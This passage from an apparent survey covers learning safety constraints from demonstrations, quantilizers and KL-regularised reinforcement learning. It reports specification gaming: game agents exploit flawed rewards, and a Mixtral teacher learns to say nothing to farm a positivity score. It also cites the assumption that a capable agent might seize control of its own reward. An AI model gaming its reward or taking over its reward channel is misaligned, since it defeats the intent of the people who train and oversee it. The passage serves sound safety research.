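CF-KKT also earned more reward on the second and third tasks, while on the others it was safer but earned less. Most of the improvements are large, but the half-cheetah results varied so much over ten repetitions that the difference could be chance. Violation rates are still high for a safety method, with the walker breaking its speed limit on 7% of steps.

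Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in four two-dimensional mazes, where they could compare maps of the inferred and true forbidden areas. They divided the area forbidden in both maps by the area forbidden in either one. This ratio averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

The training needed both the simulated violations and the KKT conditions. With only the simulated violations, the constraint rejected every step in a mixed test set, including the safe ones. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

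The robot tests did use some unsafe data. CF-KKT learned the constraints without any, but the policies in the table were trained on the mixed dataset after removing the steps that the learned constraint classed as unsafe. CF-KKT also uses the learned model away from the demonstrations, where it is least reliable. For example, if the experts never skidded, the model's predictions about skids must be extrapolated from other driving.

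### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, learn a cautious policy directly, without an explicit constraint. They were responding to a weakness in an earlier method, which multiplies the probabilities that each step of a run is safe. A run of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe then scores only 0.37, so the policy becomes too cautious. The policy also gets no credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step.

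Their algorithm, SafeQIL, scores each step separately. A classifier estimates D(s), the probability that a state s came from the demonstrations, and the step is worth

D(s) r(s, a) + (1 − D(s)) ln D(s),

where r is the task reward. If r is 1, a step in a familiar state with D = 0.9 is worth 0.89, and one in an unfamiliar state with D = 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the estimated long-run value of an action in an unfamiliar state from rising above that of a similar demonstrated one. This is meant to stop a large reward from making an unfamiliar shortcut look attractive. In the warehouse, SafeQIL would penalise X, Y and Z alike, because all three are unfamiliar.

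For each of four simulated tasks, Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations from people using a keyboard. The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the task reward in brackets. The VICRL method infers an explicit constraint.

| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49.2 (27.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circling inside boundaries | 392.2 (58.8) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
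| Pressing buttons | 299.3 (19.5) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 (1.5) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL cut the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with no constraint. VICRL was safer on three tasks but failed to complete two of them. The human demonstrators (last column) had no violations, and they also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks.

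The results for SafeQIL and CF-KKT come from different benchmarks, so they are not comparable. SafeQIL learns by acting in the environment, and its early policies will break the constraint, so it needs a simulator or a machine that can do no harm. CF-KKT needs no such runs to learn the constraint, but it needs a reward formula with known gradients and a good model. It also produces a constraint that designers can use with another policy, while SafeQIL produces only the policy.

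### Telling disasters from nuisances

An expert's route shows that the expert preferred to avoid something, but not how bad entering it would have been. If a detour around a cell adds two moves, the expert will take it whenever the penalty for entering the cell is greater than two moves. A puddle with a penalty of three moves and a lift shaft with a penalty of a million therefore lead to the same route. But if the detour grows to ten moves, the robot should go through the puddle and still avoid the shaft.

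In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) propose using the fact that people take more care near a possible disaster. In their game, a player crosses a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and moves sometimes go in a random direction. Holding a key down longer makes the move more reliable but loses the player more points. At carefulness level c, the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c).

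A one-step version shows why this helps. Suppose each level of carefulness costs k points, a random move leads over the cliff with probability q, and falling costs L points. The player's expected loss is

kc + 2^(−c) qL,

which is smallest when c = log₂(qL ln 2 / k). With k = 1 and q = 1/4, the best level is about 4.1 if a fall costs 100 points and 7.4 if it costs 1,000. An observer who sees the level can therefore work out the cost of a fall, even if nobody falls. But each extra level implies a cost twice as high, so a small error in reading the player's carefulness becomes a large error in the estimate.

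One of the researchers played the game ten times, and from these runs their program inferred a penalty for falling off the cliff that reflected how severe a fall was. For comparison, they gave a standard method 10,000 computer-generated runs that were not careful. It found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty, although in theory it would find the right answer with unlimited data.

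This evidence is promising but limited. The only human player helped to design the study and knew exactly where the danger was. Hanslope and Aitchison report considerable variation in the inferred rewards, which is unsurprising with ten runs and a signal this sensitive to error. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of carefulness, because the standard method used a different algorithm and a version of the game without random moves.

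The player also indicated how careful they were being by holding down a key. Drivers give no such signal, so a program would have to infer carefulness from something like speed, which Hanslope and Aitchison suggest as future work. But drivers also slow down to read signs or look for parking. Carefulness also depends on what the expert believes, so a driver who has not noticed the ice will drive over it without any special care.

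### Learning a barrier function

Knowing which states to avoid isn't enough to avoid them, because by the time a car reaches the boundary it may be going too fast to stop. A *barrier function* h deals with this by limiting how quickly a machine may approach the boundary. It is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f describes how the machine moves by itself and g describes the effect of the command. The command is acceptable if

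∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may move towards the boundary, but more and more slowly, and at the boundary h may not decrease.

For example, suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person who is standing still. Let h = d − 1, where d is the distance in metres, and let α(h) = 0.5h. If the command u is the robot's speed towards the person, the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 5 metres away, up to 0.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, and not at all from 1 metre away.

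A *safety filter* applies the inequality to any policy. At each moment, it selects the acceptable command closest to the policy's output. If the policy outputs 1.5 metres per second, the filter allows that speed at 5 metres and reduces it to 0.5 metres per second at 2 metres.

#### Early versions

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, gave what they believed were the first guarantees for a barrier function learned from data. Their method requires known dynamics and looks for a smooth function h that meets three conditions:

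1. h is at least a positive margin at the recorded states, except those too close to the edge of the recorded region.
2. h is below a negative margin at points in a layer just outside that region.
3. The expert's recorded command satisfies the inequality in every recorded state, with a margin to spare.

In the third condition, the demonstrations prove that a safe command exists. They are most useful if they include moves away from danger, which very careful experts may seldom have to make.

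These conditions apply only at the sampled points, so the researchers also had to check the points in between. In their two-variable example, h had to be at least 0.1 at the safe samples, and every point in the region was within about 0.0167 of a sample. If h changes by at most 6 per unit of distance, it can fall by at most 0.1 over that distance, so it stays at or above zero. The other two conditions need similar checks. The main obstacle is the amount of data required. At about 60 samples per unit of length, a square with sides of one unit needs 3,600 samples, and the equivalent region with six variables needs about 47 billion.

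Robey and colleagues also simulated two aircraft on a collision course, using six variables. They learned one barrier function from a controller's flights and another from people steering both aircraft in a web-based simulator. Both functions kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested. However, the researchers already knew the minimum distance and used it to choose the unsafe samples, so the demonstrations showed how to keep that distance but did not reveal that it was required.

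Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, added margins for errors in the model and the sensors. They also stopped sampling unsafe points from a known region. Their program instead labels the recorded states at the edge of the data as unsafe, although the expert was safe there. In a lane-keeping test in a driving simulator, where the expert was a controller recorded during one left turn, the program relabelled 40% of the safe states. One run on a different course ended in a collision.

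#### The 2025 neural version

The edge of the data is only a rough guide to danger, since experts may have had no reason to go further. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* instead uses the learning loop to find the limit. The designers supply a reference controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. The program simulates this controller with the current constraint, compares its runs with the expert's, and updates the constraint. It then uses the finished constraint to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe and trains a neural barrier function on the labels.

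The table compares this with the 2021 method and with a barrier function trained on the true labels. Each cell lists the collision rate, then the success rate.

| Task | Edge states labelled unsafe (2021) | Inferred constraint (2025) | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and round obstacle | 0%, 9.8% | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0%, 95.0% | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% |
| Car and square obstacle | 69.3%, 6.4% | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% |
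| Quadrotor near the ground | 75.0%, 0% | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% |

Inferring the constraint worked far better than labelling the edge of the data, and on the first three tasks it performed almost as well as using the true labels. The quadrotor still hit the ground in 17.1% of runs, partly because of a shortcut that saved computing time during training. Without the shortcut, the rate fell to 9.3%.

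The tests also suited the method well, because the experts were controllers that followed the same reference controller and departed from it only to avoid danger, as the program assumes. People follow this pattern less consistently. The neural version also gives no guarantee between samples, because it turns the three conditions into penalties. Its results depend heavily on a threshold that separates safe from unsafe states. Designers choose this threshold by testing, so they need some way to recognise a failure.

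### Habits that look like rules

All these methods need experts who avoid things only for safety. If an expert takes a needless detour, the learning loop treats the states on the direct route as forbidden. In the warehouse example, suppose experts take a detour 5% of the time when nothing is in the way. After one detour, there is a 12% chance that none of the three cells is forbidden. If half the experts would go round anyway, perhaps because the upper row is better lit, the chance rises to 57%. More demonstrations from people who share that preference would not reduce that chance.

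A mistake in the reward has the same effect. If designers assume that drivers care only about time, a toll road that drivers avoid to save money will look dangerous. Designers can also hide a real limit by wrongly assuming that drivers dislike hills, because that dislike would explain why drivers avoid a steep road with failing barriers, even without a safety constraint.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an imperfect reward affects CF-KKT by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to match its values. The ant with limited joint speeds then broke its limit on 89.4 steps in 1,000 instead of 15.3, and the half-cheetah on 133.5 instead of 54.3. Training the network to match both the reward's values and its gradients reduced violations on all five tasks, but that requires knowing the true reward.

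The experts must also perform close to the best that the constraint allows. Zhang and colleagues used a single demonstration to estimate how far back an ant could go and got −2.05 instead of −3, probably because that run fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well than the others. The estimated limit was too strict, which is safer than too loose but can still rule out manoeuvres that the machine needs.

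### Violations that look like permission

Flawed experts cause the opposite error when they break a rule. CF-KKT penalises any constraint that forbids what the expert did, and the early barrier methods assume that the recorded states are safe. In the warehouse, suppose the program's data includes the first detour and the crossing through X, and then a careless expert cuts through Z, which is dangerous. The program infers that Z is allowed. It also infers that Y is forbidden, even though Y may be harmless, because a forbidden cell is still needed to explain the detour.

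Drivers who roll through a stop sign at 5 mph lead the program to a more plausible error. They lose time by slowing down, so it correctly infers a speed limit at the line. But it sets the limit at 5 mph instead of zero, because the drivers slowed no further.

Experts also differ in how much risk they accept. Yoo and Seo try to correct for this by learning a distribution of possible costs, so designers can choose how much weight to give the worst outcomes. Designers can use this to make a constraint inferred from bold drivers more cautious, but they still have to know that the drivers were bold.

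Designers can catch some of these errors by asking warehouse workers whether Z is out of bounds and whether the upper row is just better lit. A neural constraint with dozens of inputs is harder to check because it can't be drawn as a map. But CF-KKT already generates examples of higher-reward behaviour that the experts did not choose, and designers could ask the experts what is wrong with some of these examples.

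## Improving on the experts while staying close to them

A policy that copies the experts perfectly is as slow as they are and has the same accidents. Designers who want a better policy have to give it a reward to optimize, such as a shorter journey, and that reward will usually leave out something that matters. One compromise is to let the policy optimize the imperfect reward but limit how far it can depart from what the experts do.

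### A flawed reward without a limit

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) trained programs on three games with rewards that were only roughly right. In the first, a car had to get over a hill on the right to reach a finish line, and the reward was how far right it was. The program parked on the hill and never finished. In the second, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, so it leaned forward and fell over. In the third, video pinball, the program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score points indefinitely.

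Designers can fix each of these rewards once they see the problem, but they can't list every trick beforehand. Demonstrations help because they contain information that the reward lacks. People playing pinball mostly hit the ball around the table, so a program that stays close to how they play will mostly do so too, even if nobody thought to forbid the trick with the bumpers.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple way to combine the two sources of information. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her *quantilizer* as a compromise between a human and a program that maximises its expected score. It works as follows:

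1. Take the distribution D of the experts' actions. An "action" can also be a whole run.
2. Rank the actions by their score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the experts' behaviour.
4. Choose among these at random, in proportion to how often the experts take them.

Suppose experts use four routes to the same place. They take the 30-minute route 50% of the time, the 28-minute route 30%, the 25-minute route 15% and the 20-minute route 5%. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer keeps only the two fastest. It takes the 20-minute route with probability 0.05/0.2, or 25%, and the 25-minute route with probability 75%. Its journeys average 23.75 minutes, compared with 28.15 for the experts. With q = 1 it would imitate the experts, and as q approaches zero it would always take the fastest route that any expert takes.

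Step 4 divides the probability of each action it keeps by q. An action that straddles the cut-off gets less than this, and the others get nothing. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action a therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then

Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a) c(a).

With q = 0.1, the average harm is at most ten times the experts', however flawed the score is and even if nobody knows what the harm is. This bound is much more useful for rare events than the one from total variation distance, which adds a fixed amount to the experts' rate of harm. Taylor also showed that no policy with the same cap on harm has a higher expected score.

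But a tenfold increase can make a small risk large. Suppose the experts cause a disaster in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. With q = 0.1, the worst case is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 10% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) to 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The worst case requires every disastrous action to rank in the top tenth. This is quite plausible if the score is speed and the disasters come from driving too fast. If the disastrous actions are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays the same, and if they all rank near the bottom, it falls to zero.

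#### Decisions that depend on each other

The bound is weaker when harm requires a series of unusual actions. Suppose a crash happens only if the driver does three unusual things in a row, each with probability 1/100. The experts then crash in one run in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes each decision separately can raise each probability by at most a factor of ten, to 1/10, so it may crash in one run in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as the experts. *Explained Simply*, an online introduction, warns about correlated decisions of this kind, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

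Ranking whole runs instead of single actions restores the tenfold cap. But it needs many demonstrations, because a q of 0.01 leaves only ten usable runs out of a thousand.

#### Building one

If designers can sample from a model of the expert, they can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N actions and taking the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the model. Choosing the best of ten therefore obeys the same tenfold cap as a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of actions.

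The method needs a lot of computation when q is small. Reaching the best millionth of the experts' behaviour takes about a million samples for every decision. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that this probably makes quantilizers uncompetitive with larger models that train for longer.

#### When the guarantee holds

Carey splits true performance into the score that designers write down and a hidden part that they leave out. If the hidden part is never positive, and costs the demonstrators at most k on average, then the quantilizer's true performance is at least

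(average score of the top share q) − k/q.

This formula can help designers choose q. If k is 1 point, imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average score minus 1, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees the top tenth's average minus 10. Quantilizing therefore improves the guarantee only if the top tenth averages more than 9 points above the overall average, and otherwise imitation is the better choice.

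The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be a large benefit. Suppose one expert action in ten does 1,000 points of hidden harm and another one in ten does 1,000 points of hidden good. These effects cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may pick the harmful action every time. If hidden gains and losses have no limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Carey's experiments gave mixed results, although Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines". The quantilizers did better than the reward-maximising programs in all three games. In the hopping task, which had 3,835 human runs, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but the other quantilizers barely improved on it. In the car and pinball games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee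 applied. One likely reason for the weak results is that the quantilizers learned from only part of the data. With q = 0.1, for example, a quantilizer would learn from only 38 of the 380 pinball runs.

### If the base behaviour is unsafe

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even though nobody has checked the individual apples, but only because most of the heap is good. For example, if nearly all drivers roll through stop signs, a quantilizer that ranks them by speed will discard the few who stop.

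*Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody can write down the distribution of good human actions, so designers would have to train a model on records of human behaviour and sample from that. They could ask the model for the actions of a good and very capable person, but it might produce the actions of someone who only believes they are good. A smaller q selects stranger samples, further from the behaviour designers had reason to trust. The essay concludes that making a quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous.

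One reader replied that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than an ordinary optimiser, not safer than the model it samples from, and that it suits tasks where the data are safe and a little selection is enough. This is a good answer for a task like driving, where choosing from the smoothest tenth of careful drivers' runs would already be useful. The same reader thought unsafe training data were a more important weakness than the trade-off between power and safety.

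Another reader suggested improving the model gradually by repeatedly training it on its better outputs, so that each round would need only mild selection. But the caps multiply across rounds, so three rounds with q = 0.1 could make a disaster 1,000 times as likely as in the original data.

### KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Most designers who limit an optimiser do it with a penalty instead of a cut-off. They start with a base policy π₀, often an imitation of the experts, and look for the policy π that maximises

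E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward and β sets the price of moving away from the base policy. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same algebra as fully probabilistic design, with −r/β in place of the penalty ω. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, in which the base policy is the prior and the reward acts as the evidence. It adds that many practical algorithms only approximate this objective.

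An action that the base policy never takes stays impossible, whatever its reward. But a rare action can become more likely, with no fixed cap on the increase. For example, if a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base policy and a flawed reward gives it one point more than everything else, it could become much more likely.

| β | Weight relative to other actions | Probability of disaster |
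|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a small risk into the most likely outcome. The same problem remains if designers limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 is never more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, and it can raise the disaster's probability to 0.1% at most. Another policy within the same 2.3-nat limit could raise it to about 32%. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over everything the policy does, so it can stay small even when one ratio is enormous.

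This kind of penalty is best known from the training of language models. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, training on reward alone makes a model's range of outputs collapse. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested the penalty with a flawed reward learned from human preferences, and the policy did much better with the penalty than without it. When the researchers adjusted the reward model to give deliberately cautious estimates, the policy did better without the penalty. Staying close to the base policy is therefore one way to deal with a flawed reward, but a more cautious reward can sometimes make this unnecessary.

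### Probability that an imitator leaves over

The penalty measures distance from the base policy, which is usually only a model of the people designers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the difference between the model and those people can defeat the purpose of the penalty.

Suppose an expert never drives into an obstacle, but an imitator trained on the expert's log does so with probability 1 in 1,000. It's a good imitator, since the forward KL divergence from expert to imitator is only 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the expert, because it sometimes does something the expert never does. Training the imitator makes the divergence from expert to imitator small, but it doesn't limit the divergence from the new policy to the expert.

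The leftover probability partly reflects real uncertainty. An imitator that has never seen a junction with all its traffic lights out can't reliably predict what the expert would do there, so a careful imitator has to give some probability to many actions. This ordinarily does little damage because the imitator seldom chooses the unlikely ones, but an optimiser searches for whichever of them has the highest reward.

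#### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an idealised imitator called ξ, which uses Solomonoff induction. It gives every computable model of the expert a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the model's program. It then updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the expert.

Take any program in this collection, such as "drive like a careful person". The collection also contains a modified program: "drive like a careful person until all the traffic lights are out, then do whatever earns the most reward". If the lights have never all been out, both programs have made exactly the same predictions, so no amount of data has favoured one over the other. The modified program is longer by at most

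Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d bits.

The K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the reward (a score between 0 and 1 for the whole future), E is the new event, and v is the level of reward to reach. ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave the history so far, and d is a small constant. The modified programs therefore keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

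The theorem follows. For any reward U, any event E that happens for the first time, and any v below the best achievable value, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats,

or Δ bits. (The published statement divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser limit.) In words, once something new and easily described happens, a policy can pursue nearly the highest possible reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. If Δ were 20 bits, the total cost for the rest of the policy's life would be at most 13.9 nats.

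The bound does not depend on how safe the experts were or how long the policy runs. More training data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and this happens extraordinarily slowly. For example, the time step reaching a large round number is a new event with a short description. A policy can also imitate the base policy until such an event occurs and then use its whole KL budget.

A limit on total variation distance would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best for the flawed reward, even if the base policy copies the expert perfectly.

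The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that a training algorithm will find it. It also doesn't establish whether high reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is, because a sufficiently capable program might get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it. That assumption is much less natural for a lane-keeping system than for a general-purpose AI agent. No real computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the result applies to actual neural networks only by analogy.

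#### A teacher that stops talking

To test whether real systems behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The original model played the student and also served as the base policy. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

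The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, the usual method in the field, but either the reward outweighed the penalty or the teacher learned nothing. They then gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation and designed the network to enforce it.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Because empty replies are short, the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one conversation, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it trying and had moderate success.

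Most of the divergence from the base model came at the start. After a few empty replies, the base model also gave a high probability to further ones, so continuing added very little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. Designers should therefore look at the total divergence over a run, because the average per step can be low even when the policy switches early to quite different behaviour.

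GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less from the base model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model would do with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They did not measure this in the training data, but if they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model of them, as their argument predicts.

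The experiment supports only part of the theory. An optimiser found a simple, non-human pattern that still had some probability under the base model. This does not show that high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was. The study was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. The harm was that the teacher was rude, which is far less serious than the disasters that motivate the theorem.

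### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the imitator. Instead of averaging over models of the expert, a *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models remain plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
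| Steer around | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Drive on | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.78. The remaining 0.22 is the probability that the imitator requests instructions from a person. This probability rises as the models' predictions differ more.

If one of the models in the set is the true expert μ, then the pessimistic imitator ν never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. For any policy π, it follows that

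KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

A policy within a given budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the expert, which an ordinary imitator could not guarantee. In the example, a policy with a finite budget can never drive on, because one plausible model gives the expert zero probability of doing so. Designers can make the set as likely as they want to include the true expert by keeping less plausible models in it, but this leads to more requests for help.

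These requests become rarer over time. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, which still allows many requests. For example, the probability could fall as one over the square root of the number of decisions, reaching 1% by the 10,000th decision, after about 200 requests.

The main weakness is that nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same possibility. A car moving at 50 km/h also can't wait for an answer, so it would need a safe action in the meantime. The guarantee covers only things the experts never do, so it doesn't protect against their bad habits.

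In the abstract of the conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make the same claims and still call the remedy theoretical. A reader commenting on an online post about the paper, which has the same title, suggests that a penalty for moving away from the true base policy should work without any special imitator. The reader acknowledges that designers can't apply such a penalty because they have only a model of that policy.

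### Thirty minutes of human driving

The June 2026 self-play study by Cornelisse and colleagues is more encouraging about staying close to an imperfect model of people. Their policy drove among copies of itself and earned +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The reward had no terms for lanes, following distances or giving way.

Without human data, the policies learned to drive fast, swerve and squeeze through narrow gaps. The researchers then trained a small imitation model, the *anchor*, on 30 minutes of expert human driving, and trained policies with a KL penalty for differing from it. Both kinds of policy were trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

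The table compares them with SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. In each of 10,000 test scenes, one car followed the policy and the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

| | Self-play, no human data | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Imitation, 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
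| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The human data also made collisions less severe. In a separate analysis, 23.3% of at-fault collisions without human data changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2.0% for an anchored policy (roughly 50 severe collisions versus one). Journeys also took longer with the anchored policies, averaging 64 steps instead of 38.

However, the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often as the policy without human data. With only 10 minutes of human driving, the total collision rate was 3.9%, higher than with none. Beyond 30 minutes, more data made little difference to the at-fault collision rate, which stayed between 0.6% and 0.8%.

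Testing against road users who cannot react can overstate or understate the risk of a collision. A real driver might brake to avoid a car that pulls out, but might also respond in a way that creates a new danger. The study counts a collision as at-fault only if the other vehicle is in front of the tested car and the tested car is moving towards it, so it excludes cases where a replayed car drives into the back of the tested car.

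The researchers also tested 200 harder scenes, both with replayed traffic and with simple rule-based drivers that react. With replayed traffic, the at-fault rate was 2.6% with 30 minutes of human data and 4.9% without. With reacting drivers, it was 2.8% with the data and 3.8% without. Human data therefore helped less when other drivers could respond, though these rule-based drivers are not a close substitute for people either.

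In replayed traffic, the trained policy reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 97% of scenes, compared with 37% for its anchor. But the study doesn't show that the policy drives better than people. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so an at-fault collision rate of 0.7% is about one at-fault collision every 20 minutes, which would be a very poor record for a human driver.

### Opposite directions of KL

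Cohen and colleagues penalise the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy‖base), which is large when the policy does things that the model of people almost never does. Cornelisse and colleagues penalise the forward KL divergence, KL(anchor‖policy), which is large when the policy stops doing things that the model often does.

Suppose a flawed reward gives one point more to an action that the anchor never takes. With the reverse penalty, the action stays impossible at any price β. With the forward penalty, a policy that gives the action a probability x and otherwise behaves like the anchor pays −λ ln(1 − x), where λ is the price. It therefore maximises

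x + λ ln(1 − x),

which gives x = 1 − λ. Cornelisse and colleagues set λ to 0.075. In this one-decision example, the policy would take the action that people never take 92.5% of the time, and behave like them for the other 7.5%. (Their full training procedure is more complicated, so the number does not carry over directly.)

The driving results are therefore not evidence against Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the reverse penalty. The two studies also used different kinds of reward. The driving reward was incomplete, but it penalised collisions and so directly discouraged the worst outcomes. The human data were needed mainly to supply conventions such as keeping a distance and giving way. A forward penalty suits this because it preserves what people commonly do. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the teacher's reward favoured the bad behaviour, and only the penalty opposed it.

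If designers mainly fear strange new behaviour, the reverse penalty is better, preferably with a cap on how much more likely any action can become. The forward penalty is better for teaching a policy to fit in with human drivers, as long as the reward or a hard constraint already covers the serious dangers. Both penalties depend on what the model of human behaviour predicts in the states the policy reaches, and a model trained on 30 minutes of driving has data from very few of those states.

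## Testing the policy and monitoring it in use

Designers have to test a policy before anyone relies on it, however they produced it. They can test whether it behaves like the experts, whether it stays within written limits, and whether it causes less harm than a chosen standard, such as the average driver or an attentive one.

A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. A car that copies skilled drivers almost perfectly, including their rolling stops, passes the resemblance test but fails the limits test. A car that obeys every traffic law but brakes so abruptly that other drivers keep hitting it passes the limits test but may fail the harm test. A car that drives more slowly than any of the experts and injures half as many people fails the resemblance test but passes the harm test. Designers therefore need to decide which test matters before they see the results, or they may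 be tempted to report whichever one the policy passed.

### From logs to supervised use

It makes sense to start with the cheapest and least dangerous tests.

| Stage | What the testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out logs | Compare the policy's actions with the experts' in runs left out of training | What happens after the policy's own mistakes |
| Closed-loop simulation | Let the policy carry out whole tasks in a simulator | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
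| Disturbed starts | Move objects, push the machine off course, add clutter | Disturbances that nobody thought of |
| Supervised use | Run the real machine with a person ready to take over | Rare events, and what would have happened without the takeover |

The first stage tests only how closely the policy matches the expert. The reactor study showed that the policy with the closest match is not always the safest. Closed-loop tests can also measure mainly resemblance, as the Sim Agents score does.

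Small disturbances can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained robot-arm policies on 45 demonstrations for each of two tasks, picking up a particular sweet and moving an object to a bowl. When they shifted the objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees, the policies succeeded in only 20–25% of runs. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) tested a sweet-sorting policy that succeeded in 62% of ordinary runs on a real robot. Its success rate fell to 50% with new starting positions and pushes during the run, 52% with unfamiliar objects nearby, and 42% with both.

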